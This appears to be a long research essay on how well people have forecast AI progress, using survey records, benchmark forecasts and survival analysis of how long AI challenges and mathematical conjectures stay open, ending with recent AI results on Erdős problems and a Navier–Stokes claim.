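He also calculated a *Brier score*, which is the average squared difference between the probability given and what happened, counting 1 for yes and 0 for no. If something happens, a 90% forecast scores 0.01 and a 10% forecast scores 0.81. Lower is better, and answering 50% to everything gives 0.25. The researchers scored 0.21. They would have scored 0.26 if they had expected every milestone 1.5 times later, and 0.29 if they had expected every milestone 1.5 times sooner.

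The score reflects the researchers' grasp of the overall pace but not of which tasks would come first. They had given eight milestones at least a 50% chance within the 5.5 years, and only four of those happened, along with six of the other 24. Giving every milestone the same 31% chance would also have scored 0.21, although the 31% is known only in hindsight. The scoring was also somewhat harsh because the analyst rounded probabilities down. A milestone with a 10% chance within five years and a 50% chance within ten counted as a 10% forecast. All six unexpected milestones were of this kind, and they account for about 70% of the total penalty.

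Several verdicts could have gone the other way. The analyst first counted StarCraft as met, but changed his mind after a reader objected, because AlphaStar had beaten professionals but had not shown that it could beat the best player on equal terms. He accepted that OpenAI's Codex could write simple Python programs, even though its training data contained examples of the algorithms being tested. He counted machine transcription as equal to a typical person's, not a professional's. He rejected the history essay because he could find no fully machine-written one that had earned high marks, while the blogger Scott Alexander accepted it in *Through a Glass Darkly*. The analyst put the number of milestones met at between 7 and 15, so a forecast could look good or poor depending on the count.

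### The same questions in 2022

Grace repeated the survey in summer 2022 with the same wording and about 740 respondents, most of them new. The table shows some of the median forecasts next to Alexander's verdicts.

| Milestone | 2016 forecast | 2022 forecast | Met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2019 | 2027 | 2019 |
| Write simple algorithms in Python | 2026 | 2025 | 2021 |
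| Write a high-school history essay | 2023 | 2025 | 2023 |
| Give good answers to questions with no definite answer | 2026 | 2032 | 2022 |
| Explain its moves in a computer game | 2026 | 2031 | 2022 |
| Beat the best humans at Angry Birds | 2020 | 2024 | Not by 2023 |
| Match the top competitors in the Putnam, a university mathematics contest | 2051 | 2027 | Not by 2023 |
| Prove theorems worthy of the top mathematics journals | 2066 | 2037 | Not by 2023 |

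The 2022 forecasts were much worse. By Alexander's count, nine milestones came earlier than the median forecast and none came later. Some had been met before the survey, such as poker, where the program Pluribus beat professionals in 2019. The oddity of being asked about something already done can't explain all the errors, because ChatGPT came out a few months after the survey and met five more milestones, which respondents had placed four to ten years away. The order in which respondents expected the milestones to be met had almost no correlation with the actual order (0.1 to 0.2).

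Alexander suspects that respondents pick a number of years that sounds right for the difficulty of the task, whatever the current year. If they always gave the same number of years, every date would have moved six years later between the surveys, and if they had firm dates in mind, none would have moved. The median shift was three years, halfway between the two, so the dates partly support him. If he is right, the 2016 panel did well partly because "about six years" happened to be right for many language tasks in 2016. But the 2022 panel had clearly noticed some progress, because it brought the two mathematical milestones in the table forward by 24 and 29 years.

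Two later survey rounds show a much larger shift for the most general milestone, the date by which machines have an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the first, which had 2,778 respondents. The second was conducted in December 2024 and published in September 2026. According to the Hungarian news site Portfolio (2026), the forecast date moved from 2061 in the 2016 survey to 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024. The forecast wait therefore fell from 45 years in 2016 to 18 in 2024.

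The predicted wait has shrunk much faster than time has passed, which does not fit the pattern Armstrong and Sotala described. Every revision also moved the date earlier, as one would expect if each panel had been too cautious. Differences between the samples could explain part of the shift. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review, warns that surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about their field. The newest survey probably has the opposite bias, because it drew its names from conferences where the leading companies now publish less.

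The wording of the question matters even more. In Grace's 2016 survey, the median forecast was 2061 for the automation of every task and 2138 for the automation of every occupation. In the newest round, the gap is still 56 years. Such large gaps suggest that respondents had not worked out an answer beforehand.

### Forecasts of benchmark scores

Forecasts of benchmark scores are easier to check because nobody has to judge whether a challenge has been met. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of the best scores as of June 2022. The median forecast for MATH was 12.7%, and the best score was 50.3%, 37.6 points higher. For MMLU the median forecast was 57.1% and the best score was 67.5%, 10.4 points higher.

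The Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger contest in 2022. Over four months, 80 "superforecasters", who had excellent records in earlier contests, and 89 experts discussed questions in teams, wrote out their reasons and competed for prizes (Hadshar, 2023, *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*). They finished on 31 October, a month before ChatGPT appeared. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* lists the probabilities they had given to the actual outcomes of four AI questions.

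| Outcome | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The superforecasters' 2.3% for the gold medal was a bad mistake, but the experts' 43.5% for QuALITY was hardly one. The four questions are not independent, since largely the same improvements in language models decided all of them, and few AI specialists took part in the contest. The same people were too optimistic about green hydrogen, which they expected to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram by 2024 when it actually cost $7.50, so their error on AI was not a general caution about technology. Across all 38 questions with known answers, most of them not about AI, the individual forecasters did no better than a formula that continued the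 current trend.

Forecasts for 2025 were considerably better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports on a survey of 421 people, recruited mainly through posts on X and a monthly newsletter, who predicted the best scores at the end of that year.

| Benchmark | Best score at the time | Median forecast | Result | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning engineering, human experts = 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 0.03 too low |
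| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 7.1 points too high |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 20 points too low |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 12.6 points too low |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 0.7 points too low |

These forecasters were unusually bullish about AI, and half of them expected machines to outdo people at every task by 2030. Their bullishness may have helped their accuracy in a year of fast progress, although those who expected later dates did about as well. Even so, they underestimated the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which was $30.4 billion rather than the $16 billion they expected.

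The forecasts for 2021–22 and for 2025 were made about equally far ahead, so lead time does not explain the difference in accuracy. In 2021 the record on MATH had barely risen, and the methods that would raise it were new. By the start of 2025, reasoning models already existed and forecasters could extend a steep curve. Armstrong and Sotala drew this distinction in 2012. They thought people could predict "grind", which takes more work of a known kind, much better than "insight", which takes a new idea. Levy was also forecasting grind when he gave the correct date for Deep Blue.

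### Szegedy's two data points

In 2020, according to Yang-Hui He, the AI researcher Christian Szegedy made a bolder extrapolation. Computers had passed people at chess in the 1990s and at Go in the 2010s, so he expected them to pass people at proving theorems by 2030. Yang-Hui He and his colleagues took this for a joke because it rested on only two data points, but Yang-Hui He now thinks the estimate was conservative.

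He has some grounds for this. In May 2026, GPT-5.4 found a counterexample to a conjecture about distances between points that the mathematician Paul Erdős had posed in 1946. If that counts as a theorem worthy of a top journal, the median forecast of 2016 was 40 years too late and Szegedy's was much closer. But Szegedy's forecast, as Yang-Hui He reports it, has no stated criterion. Settling one famous question does not mean a machine has surpassed mathematicians at proving theorems, and Will Sawin has since found a better proof of the same result.

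Even if Szegedy's guess proves too cautious, his method deserves no credit. Deep Blue won at chess in 1997, and AlphaGo won at Go in 2016, 19 years later. If the next gap is equally long, machines would master theorem proving in 2035. If each gap is half as long as the one before, they would do so in about 2026, and if each is twice as long, in 2054. All three rules fit chess and Go, because two dates give only one gap. The dates also don't show that theorem proving comes next after Go. A forecast that put laundry next would have fit them equally well but been less accurate.

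### Which way the errors run

In writing, programming and mathematics, forecasters have mostly expected slower progress than occurred. All six of the surprises in the 2016 survey involved language, code, sound or images, and the largest misses on benchmarks were in mathematics and cybersecurity. The exceptions are small. One is SWE-bench Verified, and another is *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset*, a question on the public forecasting site Metaculus, where the median forecast was 76.3% and the result was 69.6%.

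The researchers surveyed in 2016 predicted success too early for physical work and games. They gave machines an even chance of handling laundry within 5.5 years, and were 90% sure that a machine would beat the best Angry Birds players by 2022. Some famous individuals also predicted success too early. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists because machines would read scans better within five years, but hospitals were still hiring radiologists in 2021. Also in 2016, Elon Musk promised that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017, and none did. Both are single remarks that became famous because they failed, so they are weaker evidence about forecasters in general than the survey is.

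Forecasts about games look too early partly because of how they were scored. Grace asked what a rich laboratory could do if it tried, but Rethink Priorities and Alexander could only check what had been done in public. A laboratory that could have beaten the best Angry Birds players in 2022 had little reason to try, and if none tried, the forecast would still count as wrong. Laundry is stronger evidence that forecasters expected machines too soon, because a machine that folds it well would be worth money.

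## How can the challenges that are still open be counted?

Folding laundry is still an open challenge, so the time it has stood so far is only a minimum for its standing time. Doctors have the same problem when they study how long patients live after a diagnosis, because some patients are still alive when the study ends. They use a branch of statistics called *survival analysis*, which can also handle open challenges, though data on challenges violate more of its assumptions than data on patients do.

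### The survival curve and the yearly chance of falling

A *survival curve*, written S(t), gives the share of challenges still standing at age t, in years. It starts at 1, when every challenge is new, and never rises. The hazard is the chance that a challenge still standing will fall within the next year.

Anyone who knows one of the two quantities can calculate the other. A challenge still stands after three years only if it survived each of the three, so the yearly shares multiply:

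S(t) = (1 − h₁) × (1 − h₂) × … × (1 − hₜ)

where h₁ is the chance of falling in the first year, h₂ the chance in the second, and so on. With yearly chances of 10%, 20% and 50%, the share still standing after three years is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.36. Going the other way, the curve drops from 0.72 after two years to 0.36 after three, so the chance in the third year was 50%.

With exact dates instead of whole years, the hazard becomes a rate that can change from moment to moment. Belzile, Davison and colleagues (2021), in *Is there a cap on longevity?*, a review of research on extreme old age, give the formula for this case:

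S(t) = e^(−H(t))

H(t) is the hazard added up from age 0 to age t. A steady hazard of 0.1 a year adds up to 1 over ten years, which leaves e^(−1), or 37%, of challenges still standing. Over a single year it leaves 90.5%, so the chance that a challenge is met within a year is 9.5%, as in the imaginary world where nothing ever changed.

Leaving out the open challenges causes right truncation, which makes every average too short. Treating them as met on the day of the count is also wrong, since each will last longer. *Pitfalls in time-to-event analysis of registry data* (Alligon, Mahlaoui and Bouaziz, 2024) measured the error from leaving out unfinished cases, using 1,000 simulated patients whose true median time was 25. For about 31% of them, observation stopped too early to see the end. Dropping those patients gave a median of 22.06, while the standard method, which keeps them, gave 25.09.

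### Nine challenges, step by step

Edward Kaplan and Paul Meier published that method in 1958. *Survival Analysis Part I* (Clark, Bradburn and colleagues, 2003) explains the idea with cancer patients. To stay free of relapse for 45 days, a patient must get through the first 36 days and then the next nine, so we can estimate the two probabilities separately and multiply them. A patient who leaves the study on day 40 still helps to estimate the first probability.

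For challenges, the steps are:

1. Put the challenges in order of age, using the age at the fall for those that have fallen and the present age for those still open.
2. At each fall, count the challenges that had reached that age, including the one that fell.
3. Work out what share of them survived the fall.
4. Multiply the curve's previous value by that share.

The table does this for nine challenges as they stood on 1 October 2026. It dates the chess challenge from Shannon's paper and the Go challenge from Good's article. Two of the nine count as open. One is Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-written questions that came out in January 2025. The other is the RoboCup goal, set by organisers of robot football in 1997, of building a robot team that can beat the human world champions by 2050.

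| Age in years | Challenge | Number that reached this age | Share that survived the fall | Survival curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GLUE | 9 | 8/9 | 0.89 |
| 1.6 | SQuAD | 8 | 7/8 | 0.78 |
| 1.7 | Humanity's Last Exam (open) | 7 | No fall | 0.78 |
| 5 | ARC-AGI-1 | 6 | 5/6 | 0.65 |
| 8 | Winograd schemas | 5 | 4/5 | 0.52 |
| 25 | Switchboard | 4 | 3/4 | 0.39 |
| 29 | RoboCup goal (open) | 3 | No fall | 0.39 |
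| 47 | Chess | 2 | 1/2 | 0.19 |
| 51 | Go | 1 | 0/1 | 0 |

Humanity's Last Exam is counted as still standing at ages 1 and 1.6, then leaves the count without lowering the curve. Each later fall lowers the curve more than it would have if the exam had stayed, because ARC-AGI-1, for example, is now one of six remaining challenges instead of one of seven.

The median standing time is the age at which the curve first reaches 0.5 or less, and here it is 25 years. If we drop the two open challenges, the median of the other seven is 8 years.

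The sample is hand-picked and proves nothing about AI. Other changes would move the median just as easily. Whether Humanity's Last Exam is still open depends on the pass mark, and models gained 30 percentage points on it in one year, according to Stanford HAI. If the exam had already fallen, the curve would be at 0.44 after eight years instead of 0.52, and the median would drop from 25 years to 8. Starting chess at the Fredkin Prize and Go at Deep Blue's win would make the median 17 years. Even with the nine cases as they are, the usual formula for sampling error puts the share still standing after eight years between 17% and 86%. The curve ends at zero only because the oldest of the nine has fallen. If Go were still open, the curve would stop at 0.19.

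### Constant, rising and falling chances

A Kaplan-Meier curve ends with the oldest case, so extending it to greater ages requires assuming a mathematical shape. In medical examples from Clark and colleagues, the chance of dying stays constant in healthy people, rises in leukaemia patients, and falls in patients recovering from surgery. A challenge's chance of being met would stay constant if breakthroughs arrived at random. It might rise with age if researchers build on each other's attempts, or fall if they lose interest.

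The *exponential* curve has a constant hazard, which is the chance per unit of time that a challenge still open is met. In the *Weibull* curve, e^(−(t/s)^k), s sets the time scale, and the hazard rises with age if k is above 1, falls if k is below 1, and is constant if k is exactly 1, which gives the exponential curve. The *Pareto* curve, (t₀/t)^a, starts at a minimum age t₀ and has a hazard of a/t, so a challenge that is ten times as old has a tenth of the hazard.

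Here are four such curves, each with a median of ten years.

| Curve | Share standing after t years | After 20 years | After 40 years | Chance of falling in the year after age 10 | Chance of falling in the year after age 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 2^(−t/10) | 25% | 6% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| Weibull, k = 2 | 2^(−(t/10)²) | 6% | Under 0.01% | 14% | 34% |
| Weibull, k = ½ | 2^(−√(t/10)) | 38% | 25% | 3.3% | 2.0% |
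| Pareto, a = 1, from age 5 | 5/t | 25% | 13% | 9.1% | 3.2% |

The exponential and Pareto curves agree at 10 and 20 years, although the chance that an open challenge is met in a given year stays constant under the exponential curve and falls with age under the Pareto curve. By 40 years, about six of 100 challenges would still be open under the exponential curve and about twelve under the Pareto curve, a difference only just large enough to tell the curves apart. The choice of curve therefore matters most at ages that few challenges have reached.

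Plotting H(t), the added-up hazard, against age shows whether the chance that an open challenge is met changes as it gets older. The plot is a straight line if the chance is constant, bends upwards if it is rising, and flattens if it is falling. Among the nine challenges, H(t) climbs by 0.25 in the first 1.6 years and by only 0.69 in the next 23, so the chance seems to fall with age.

But that could happen even if no challenge became harder to beat. Suppose half of all challenges have a 50% chance of falling every year and the other half a 5% chance. In the first year 27.5% of them fall. After five years nearly all the easy ones are gone, and only 6.7% of the remaining challenges fall in the sixth year. *The Lindy Effect* (Ord, 2023) shows that a suitable mixture of constant chances produces a curve with a Pareto tail. The nine challenges are a mixture, since GLUE and SQuAD are language tests,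 while chess and Go are goals people set when computers could barely play.

More data of the same kind can't settle the question. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves this for a related problem, whether an AI system's risk of failure changes as it works through a task. Some researchers had inferred a falling risk from the way success rates decline with task length. Zhao showed that the commonly fitted curves never rule out a rising risk, because tasks also differ in difficulty. Running each task several times helps, because all its runs share the same difficulty.

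Nobody can repeat a challenge, because machines can meet it for the first time only once. Zhao mentions another solution, from econometrics, which is to record the traits that make cases differ. For challenges, these might include the type of task, the gap between the first machine score and the pass mark, and whether a program can check the answer. If the chance of being met still falls with age among challenges with similar traits, age is a more plausible cause, though the challenges may differ in ways nobody recorded.

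### Which assumptions fail for AI challenges

The method also assumes that the sample represents all challenges. There is no complete list of declared challenges to sample from, and people mostly remember the famous ones. Belzile and colleagues describe the same problem with very old people. The Gerontology Research Group publishes the names of people verified to have passed 110, but record-holders are more likely than others to be listed. Statisticians can correct for a known distortion, such as right truncation, but the size of this one is unknown, so Belzile and colleagues consider the list unsuitable for statistics. They use a database whose contributors follow written collection rules. Bergal gives a similar warning in *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* about fitting survival curves to conjectures that people happen to remember.

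Old challenges also tend to enter a list late. Someone who adds the RoboCup goal in 2026 does so only because it has lasted 29 years. If it had been met after three, it might never have made the list. It should therefore count among the survivors only from age 29. Including it at ages 1 to 25, as the worked example does, makes early successes look rarer than they were. In another simulation by Alligon and colleagues, ignoring late entry gave a median of 31.25 when the true value was 25, while the corrected method gave 24.44. Dropping open cases causes the opposite error, but there is no reason to expect the two to cancel out.

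Benchmarks often go out of use before any machine has met them. The Kaplan-Meier method assumes that a case which leaves the study has the same prospects as those that remain. This seems unlikely for benchmarks, which researchers may drop because models have almost solved them or because the answer key is faulty. If no machine can meet a benchmark any more because nobody runs it, statisticians call its retirement a *competing risk*. Alligon and colleagues cite a study of relapse after stem-cell transplants in which some patients died first. Treating those deaths as ordinary departures from the study gave a five-year relapse risk of 51.5%, while the correct figure was 31.6%. Treating retired benchmarks the same way would make machines look more successful than they were.

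Challenges are also met in groups, as when o1 met both MATH and GPQA, but the method treats each one as an independent event. Fifty challenges met by five new models provide much less information than fifty met independently, so the true uncertainty is larger than the usual formula gives.

Perhaps the most damaging assumption is that a challenge's chance of being met depends on its age and not on the calendar year. Clark and colleagues warn that a new treatment can make patients from different years impossible to compare. In AI, a new training method can likewise change the prospects of every open challenge at once. Suppose every challenge had a 2% yearly chance of being met until 2012 and a 30% chance since then. A challenge from 1990 would seem to become much easier at age 22, while one from 2015 would seem easy from the start, even though age had no effect on either.

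Belzile and colleagues use a *Lexis diagram* to separate the effects of age and calendar time. It has the calendar year along the bottom and age up the side, so each case is a diagonal line that starts at age zero and rises by one year every year. Many lines end at the same height if age matters, or above the same date if the calendar matters. Machines met the challenges set by MATH, GPQA and ARC-AGI-1 between September and December 2024, at ages of 42, 10 and 61 months, which looks like an effect of the calendar.

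Separating the effects completely is harder, because a challenge's age is always the calendar year minus the year it was set. If challenges set later are also easier or harder than earlier ones, then age, calendar year and the year set each have their own trend, but any two of these values determine the third. Estimating all three trends then requires an assumption or outside evidence about one of them.

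### Lists of open problems from 2025 and 2026

Several groups have recently compiled lists that could partly serve as a register. *OpenFrontiers* (Yao, Wang and Zhang, 2026) is by far the largest, with 12,151 problem records from 62 collections. Mathematics makes up 93.4% of the records. Only 27.9% include the year the problem was posed, and 46.0% are marked "unassessed", meaning that the source doesn't say the problem is still open. Even the "open" label is taken from the source without being checked.

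Checking whether a challenge is still open is hard, as Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke explain in *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025). On 31 October 2025 a website devoted to the problems of Paul Erdős listed 685 of 1,105 as open, but some may have been solved decades ago in papers that most mathematicians have forgotten. A survival curve that included such a problem would show it as open for years after it was solved.

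Yao and colleagues also built a smaller set of 200 mathematical problems, all stated in Lean's formal language. In 2026, 110 of them were solved, and 90 are still open. The researchers searched for solved and unsolved problems separately and chose how many of each to include, so 55% is not the share of open problems solved in a year. Published solutions credit an AI system with the key mathematics for 55 of the 110 solved problems, and these are clustered, with 46 crediting OpenAI models.

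*The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (2026) counts 717 open-problem records in papers that made substantial use of AI, and only 103 of them remain open. This probably badly undercounts the open ones, because researchers have more reason to publish when they solve a problem than when they fail. The year the problem was posed is missing from 388 of the records. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) raises a similar objection to a project that screened 700 Erdős conjectures and reported 13 successes. Those figures don't give a success rate, because some of the 13 were solutions found in older publications and nobody had confirmed that all 700 were open to begin with.

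*FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) is a better model because its makers chose the problems before anyone knew which would be solved. Thomas Bloom, who runs the Erdős website, picked the open problems that seemed hardest and most interesting. The set can therefore show how long prominent hard problems stay open from now on, but not how long problems in general do. *AI Discovery in Combinatorics* (2026) names other collections with criteria that a program can check, including HorizonMath and Formal Conjectures. Two problems in its own collection were solved while the researchers were still writing the paper. A register should keep such cases, because deleting them would remove the problems that were solved fastest.

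Outside mathematics, *Apodex Discovery* (2026) describes a registry of 423 real-world problems, 20 of which are in the first release. Some have no known answer when testing starts, but it must be possible to recognise a correct one. Choosing problems that can be checked this way is sensible for a benchmark, but it leaves out much of what people want machines to do.

Modelling how long AI benchmarks last would require more than a list of problems. The regression by Akhtar and colleagues comes close, but it compares benchmarks of different ages at one moment instead of following each over time. Its selection rules also favour benchmarks that are still in use. Benchmarks taken from company reports had to appear in at least five reports, and every benchmark needed a reasonably current ranking, which excluded BIG-Bench, for example. Akhtar and colleagues recommend tracking scores continuously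 in future work.

### A study that could answer the question

A sound study would register each challenge when somebody declares it, under a rule that prevents researchers from picking only famous ones. The rule might include every benchmark paper from certain conferences and every prize with written terms. Each entry would set the pass mark, the human baseline and the test conditions, including cost and tools. The dispute over GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 shows why the conditions matter.

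The organisers would then run the leading models on every open benchmark once a year, whether or not anyone else still cared about it. This would mostly solve the problems of retired benchmarks and of games such as Angry Birds, which laboratories had little reason to attempt. Robot football is too expensive to test this way, so physical challenges would still depend on public attempts.

To separate age from the calendar, the researchers could fit a regression of this form:

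log h = a(age) + b × year + c × log(effort)

Here *h* is the hazard and *a(age)* is a curve that can take any shape. If *b* is 0.1, the hazard of every open challenge rises by about 10.5% with each calendar year. If *c* is 0.5, doubling the research effort raises the hazard by about 41%. The formula assumes that challenges set in different years are otherwise alike, so the register would also have to record traits such as the type of task.

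Effort is the hardest thing on this list to measure. The number of teams, the computing time and the prize money are possible proxies, but laboratories tend to take on a challenge when they already expect to win, so a high value of *c* might reflect good judgement about timing more than the effect of the work. Using the previous year's effort would reduce this problem but not remove it.

If each challenge had a 9.5% chance of being met in any given year, it would take about seven years for 100 of 200 registered challenges to be met, enough to estimate that yearly chance to within roughly 20% of its value. By then, the register would contain no challenge older than seven years. To learn about older ones, the organisers would have to add existing challenges from old prize announcements and conference proceedings, including forgotten ones, and count each only from its age when it was added.

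## Do older mathematical problems resist machines longer?

Mathematics, unlike AI, has a long list of open problems with dates. Mathematicians usually know who posed a conjecture (a statement its author believes but can't prove) and when, and a proof or a counterexample settles it. Two studies used such records to estimate how long conjectures stay open.

### How long conjectures last

In 2014, AI Impacts collected conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia, and in 2020 it updated their status. Bergal reports that their Kaplan-Meier curve, which counts open conjectures up to their present age, closely follows an exponential with a half-life of 117 years. At that rate, an open conjecture has about a 0.6% chance of being resolved in any year, whatever its age. The fit leaves out the oldest point, at 750 years, because the curve reaches zero there, which the spreadsheet function couldn't handle.

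Bergal lists several ways memory may distort the sample. People may remember an old conjecture more readily if somebody solved it, which would make the estimated half-life too short. Especially hard conjectures may also be more famous, which would make it too long. Nobody knows which effect is larger.

Bergal suggests that the curve could inform a *prior*, an estimate made before seeing other evidence, for open theoretical problems in AI, to the extent that these resemble mathematical ones. The curve is a poor guide to declared challenges, because a half-life of 117 years gives a problem only a 3% chance of being solved within five years, and machines met most of the benchmarks in the earlier sections within that time. The benchmarks' makers usually chose tasks that people could already do, whereas nobody has yet solved an open conjecture.

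The other study began with a magazine forecast. In December 2010, New Scientist used the lifetimes of 18 solved problems to estimate about a 50% chance that "P versus NP" would be solved by 2024. (The problem asks whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check.) *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures* (Hisano and Sornette, 2012) repeated the exercise with open problems included. Hisano and Sornette found dates for 144 conjectures on Wikipedia's list, of which 60 were solved and 84 open. An exponential distribution with an average wait of 100 years (a rate of 0.01 a year) fitted about as well as three more complicated curves. They concluded that they could not reject the exponential, which does not show that it is correct.

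Their main doubt is that the growth of mathematics alone can produce a convincing curve. The number of conjectures on their list grew by about 2% a year, roughly in step with the world's population. Suppose mathematicians posed 10 conjectures before 1872, another 10 in the next 35 years, then 20, 40 and 80 in the three 35-year periods up to 2012, and nobody ever solved any of them. In 2012 half of the 160 conjectures would be more than 35 years old, a quarter more than 70 and an eighth more than 105, exactly as if conjectures had a half-life of 35 years.

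When Hisano and Sornette excluded everything under 20 years, the ages of the open conjectures and the lifetimes of the solved ones both lay close to the curve that 2% growth would produce, apart from four extreme cases. They also suspected that the list lacks many conjectures that were solved within a few decades, because those seldom become famous.

Bergal's method avoids the error in this example because it counts an open conjecture only up to its present age. The method doesn't remove the other effect of growth, which is that more mathematicians with better tools may solve problems of every age sooner.

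Hisano and Sornette still made a best guess, a 41% chance that P versus NP would be solved by 2024. A rate of 0.01 a year gives that figure over the 53 years from 1971, when Stephen Cook posed the problem. But the problem had already gone unsolved for 41 of those years, and with a constant rate only the remaining 12 matter, which gives about 11%. The problem is still open, which is not very surprising under either estimate.

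### What machines have done with Erdős's problems

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed thousands of questions, often with a cash prize attached. By the summer of 2026, Thomas Bloom's website had collected and numbered 1,217 of them, of which 652 were open. Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?* describes them as ranging from minor curiosities to central open problems.

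The early successes were often rediscoveries. On Christmas morning 2025 Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate who worked with his friend Liam Price, posted an AI proof of problem 333 that he believed was the first of its kind. Within hours another user pointed out that Erdős had settled the problem in a 1977 paper, as Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* recounts. The table separates rediscoveries from new solutions, using Quanta's account and *FrontierMath Erdős*.

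| Project | Problems tried | New solutions | Already solved in older papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barreto and Price, December 2025 to May 2026 | Unknown | 2 | At least 1 |
| DeepMind, January 2026 | 700 | 4 | 9 |
| DeepMind, May 2026 | 353 formal statements | 4 clear, 3 partial or disputed | None reported |
| OpenAI, May 2026 | Unknown | 1 | None reported |
| OpenAI, August 2026 | Unknown | 3 | None reported |
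| Epoch AI, problems open in August 2026 | 68 conjectures | 2 on a fixed budget, 5 in all | None reported |

That makes about 19 new solutions, if no problem appears twice. The true total is higher, because hobbyists and students solved many others with public chatbots.

The amount of human help varied widely. Price repeatedly asked a chatbot for a solution and had a fresh copy check it. He says he doesn't know enough mathematics to verify the results, so Barreto helped him find mathematicians who could. Wouter van Doorn, who works in customer service and almost finished a master's degree in mathematics, credits AI with most of the ideas in his recent papers but simplifies and generalises the proofs himself. DeepMind said its May system worked autonomously and cost a few hundred dollars per problem.

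The most important of these results concerns the unit distance problem of 1946, which asks how many pairs among a given number of points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Most mathematicians believed Erdős's proposed answer, which stood for 80 years while many researchers worked on it. In May 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model disproved it, using ideas from algebraic number theory that nobody had successfully applied to the problem. Yang-Hui He instead credits GPT-5.4. Nine leading mathematicians examined and streamlined the proof in a companion paper, where Tim Gowers wrote that he would have recommended the proof to a top journal without hesitation.

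When OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* in August, it said that each problem had gone at least a decade without progress on its main result, and that each solution had cost under $2,000. Willison (2026), a programmer and blogger, pointed out that OpenAI did not say how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without solving them.

### Sixty-eight problems on a fixed budget

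Epoch AI's test removes that uncertainty, because Bloom chose its 68 conjectures in advance. Epoch gave five models one attempt at each conjecture, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours per attempt. The models had to prove or disprove the conjecture in Lean. They had no internet access but could use a stored library of 476,000 mathematics papers. GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68, and the other four models solved none.

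Epoch then let Astra try again with larger budgets, and over all attempts it solved five conjectures. These attempts cost more than $220,000. Astra completed 172 attempts on 56 of the 63 remaining conjectures and solved none. Of the five it solved, it solved one in all six attempts, but needed three attempts to solve each of two others once.

The oldest of the five is problem 1, which dates from 1931 and is probably the longest-standing problem that Erdős posed. It concerns sets of whole numbers in which every selection has a different sum. The set 1, 2, 4, 8 works, and so does 3, 5, 6, 7, whose largest number is smaller. Doubling from 1 gives a set of *n* numbers whose largest is half of 2ⁿ. Erdős conjectured that the largest number is never less than some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Astra showed that for large enough sets it can be as small a fraction as one likes. The solution cost $405, so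 it doesn't count towards the score on the fixed budget.

Two of the other solved problems date from 1962 and 1982. Many partial attempts had failed to settle the 1962 problem, the Erdős–Sós conjecture about networks. Astra's proof of it is short and elegant, so a famous old problem can evidently have a simple solution that everybody missed.

The Lean checks make it almost certain that the five results are correct. They don't measure how new the ideas are, and Bloom expects the hardest of the five proofs to take time to understand.

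### Navier–Stokes and the October manuscripts

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for each of seven "Millennium" problems. One concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. The problem is whether a smooth flow can break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) claimed on 8 September that it can. About 10,000 copies of an unreleased model, working together, had found the proof in 88 hours, and GPT-6 Astra spent another 17 hours writing and checking a Lean version.

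What outsiders had confirmed by late 2026 falls short of acceptance:

- **The formal proof.** Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reported that the Lean check gave mathematicians confidence in the result. OpenAI ran the check itself but published the files, and The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* notes that anyone can run it again. Lean cannot tell whether the formal statement matches the question Clay asked, so people have to check that.
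- **The written proof.** According to NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), mathematicians believe the 166-page manuscript is technically correct but have learned little from it.
- **The prize.** Clay's rules require publication in an approved outlet and then a waiting period, as TVP World's *OpenAI claims AI solved a Millennium Prize math problem* explains. OpenAI does not intend to claim the money. In November Yang-Hui He still listed the result as awaiting confirmation and expected a committee's check to take more than a year.

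OpenAI's solution uses a smooth outside force acting on the fluid, which Clay's text permits. Scientific American reported that the problem as written is solved, but that many experts had in mind a fluid with no such force, and it isn't clear that the method works without one. By Clay's written criterion, the problem was provisionally solved in September 2026, 26 years after Clay set it and 92 years after Jean Leray's 1934 work raised the question.

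This result alone is no evidence that famous problems are now being settled faster. Counting the Poincaré conjecture, which was settled earlier, mathematicians and machines have settled two of Clay's seven problems in 26 years. Bergal's rate predicts 1.0 settled problems over that period, and Hisano and Sornette's predicts 1.6.

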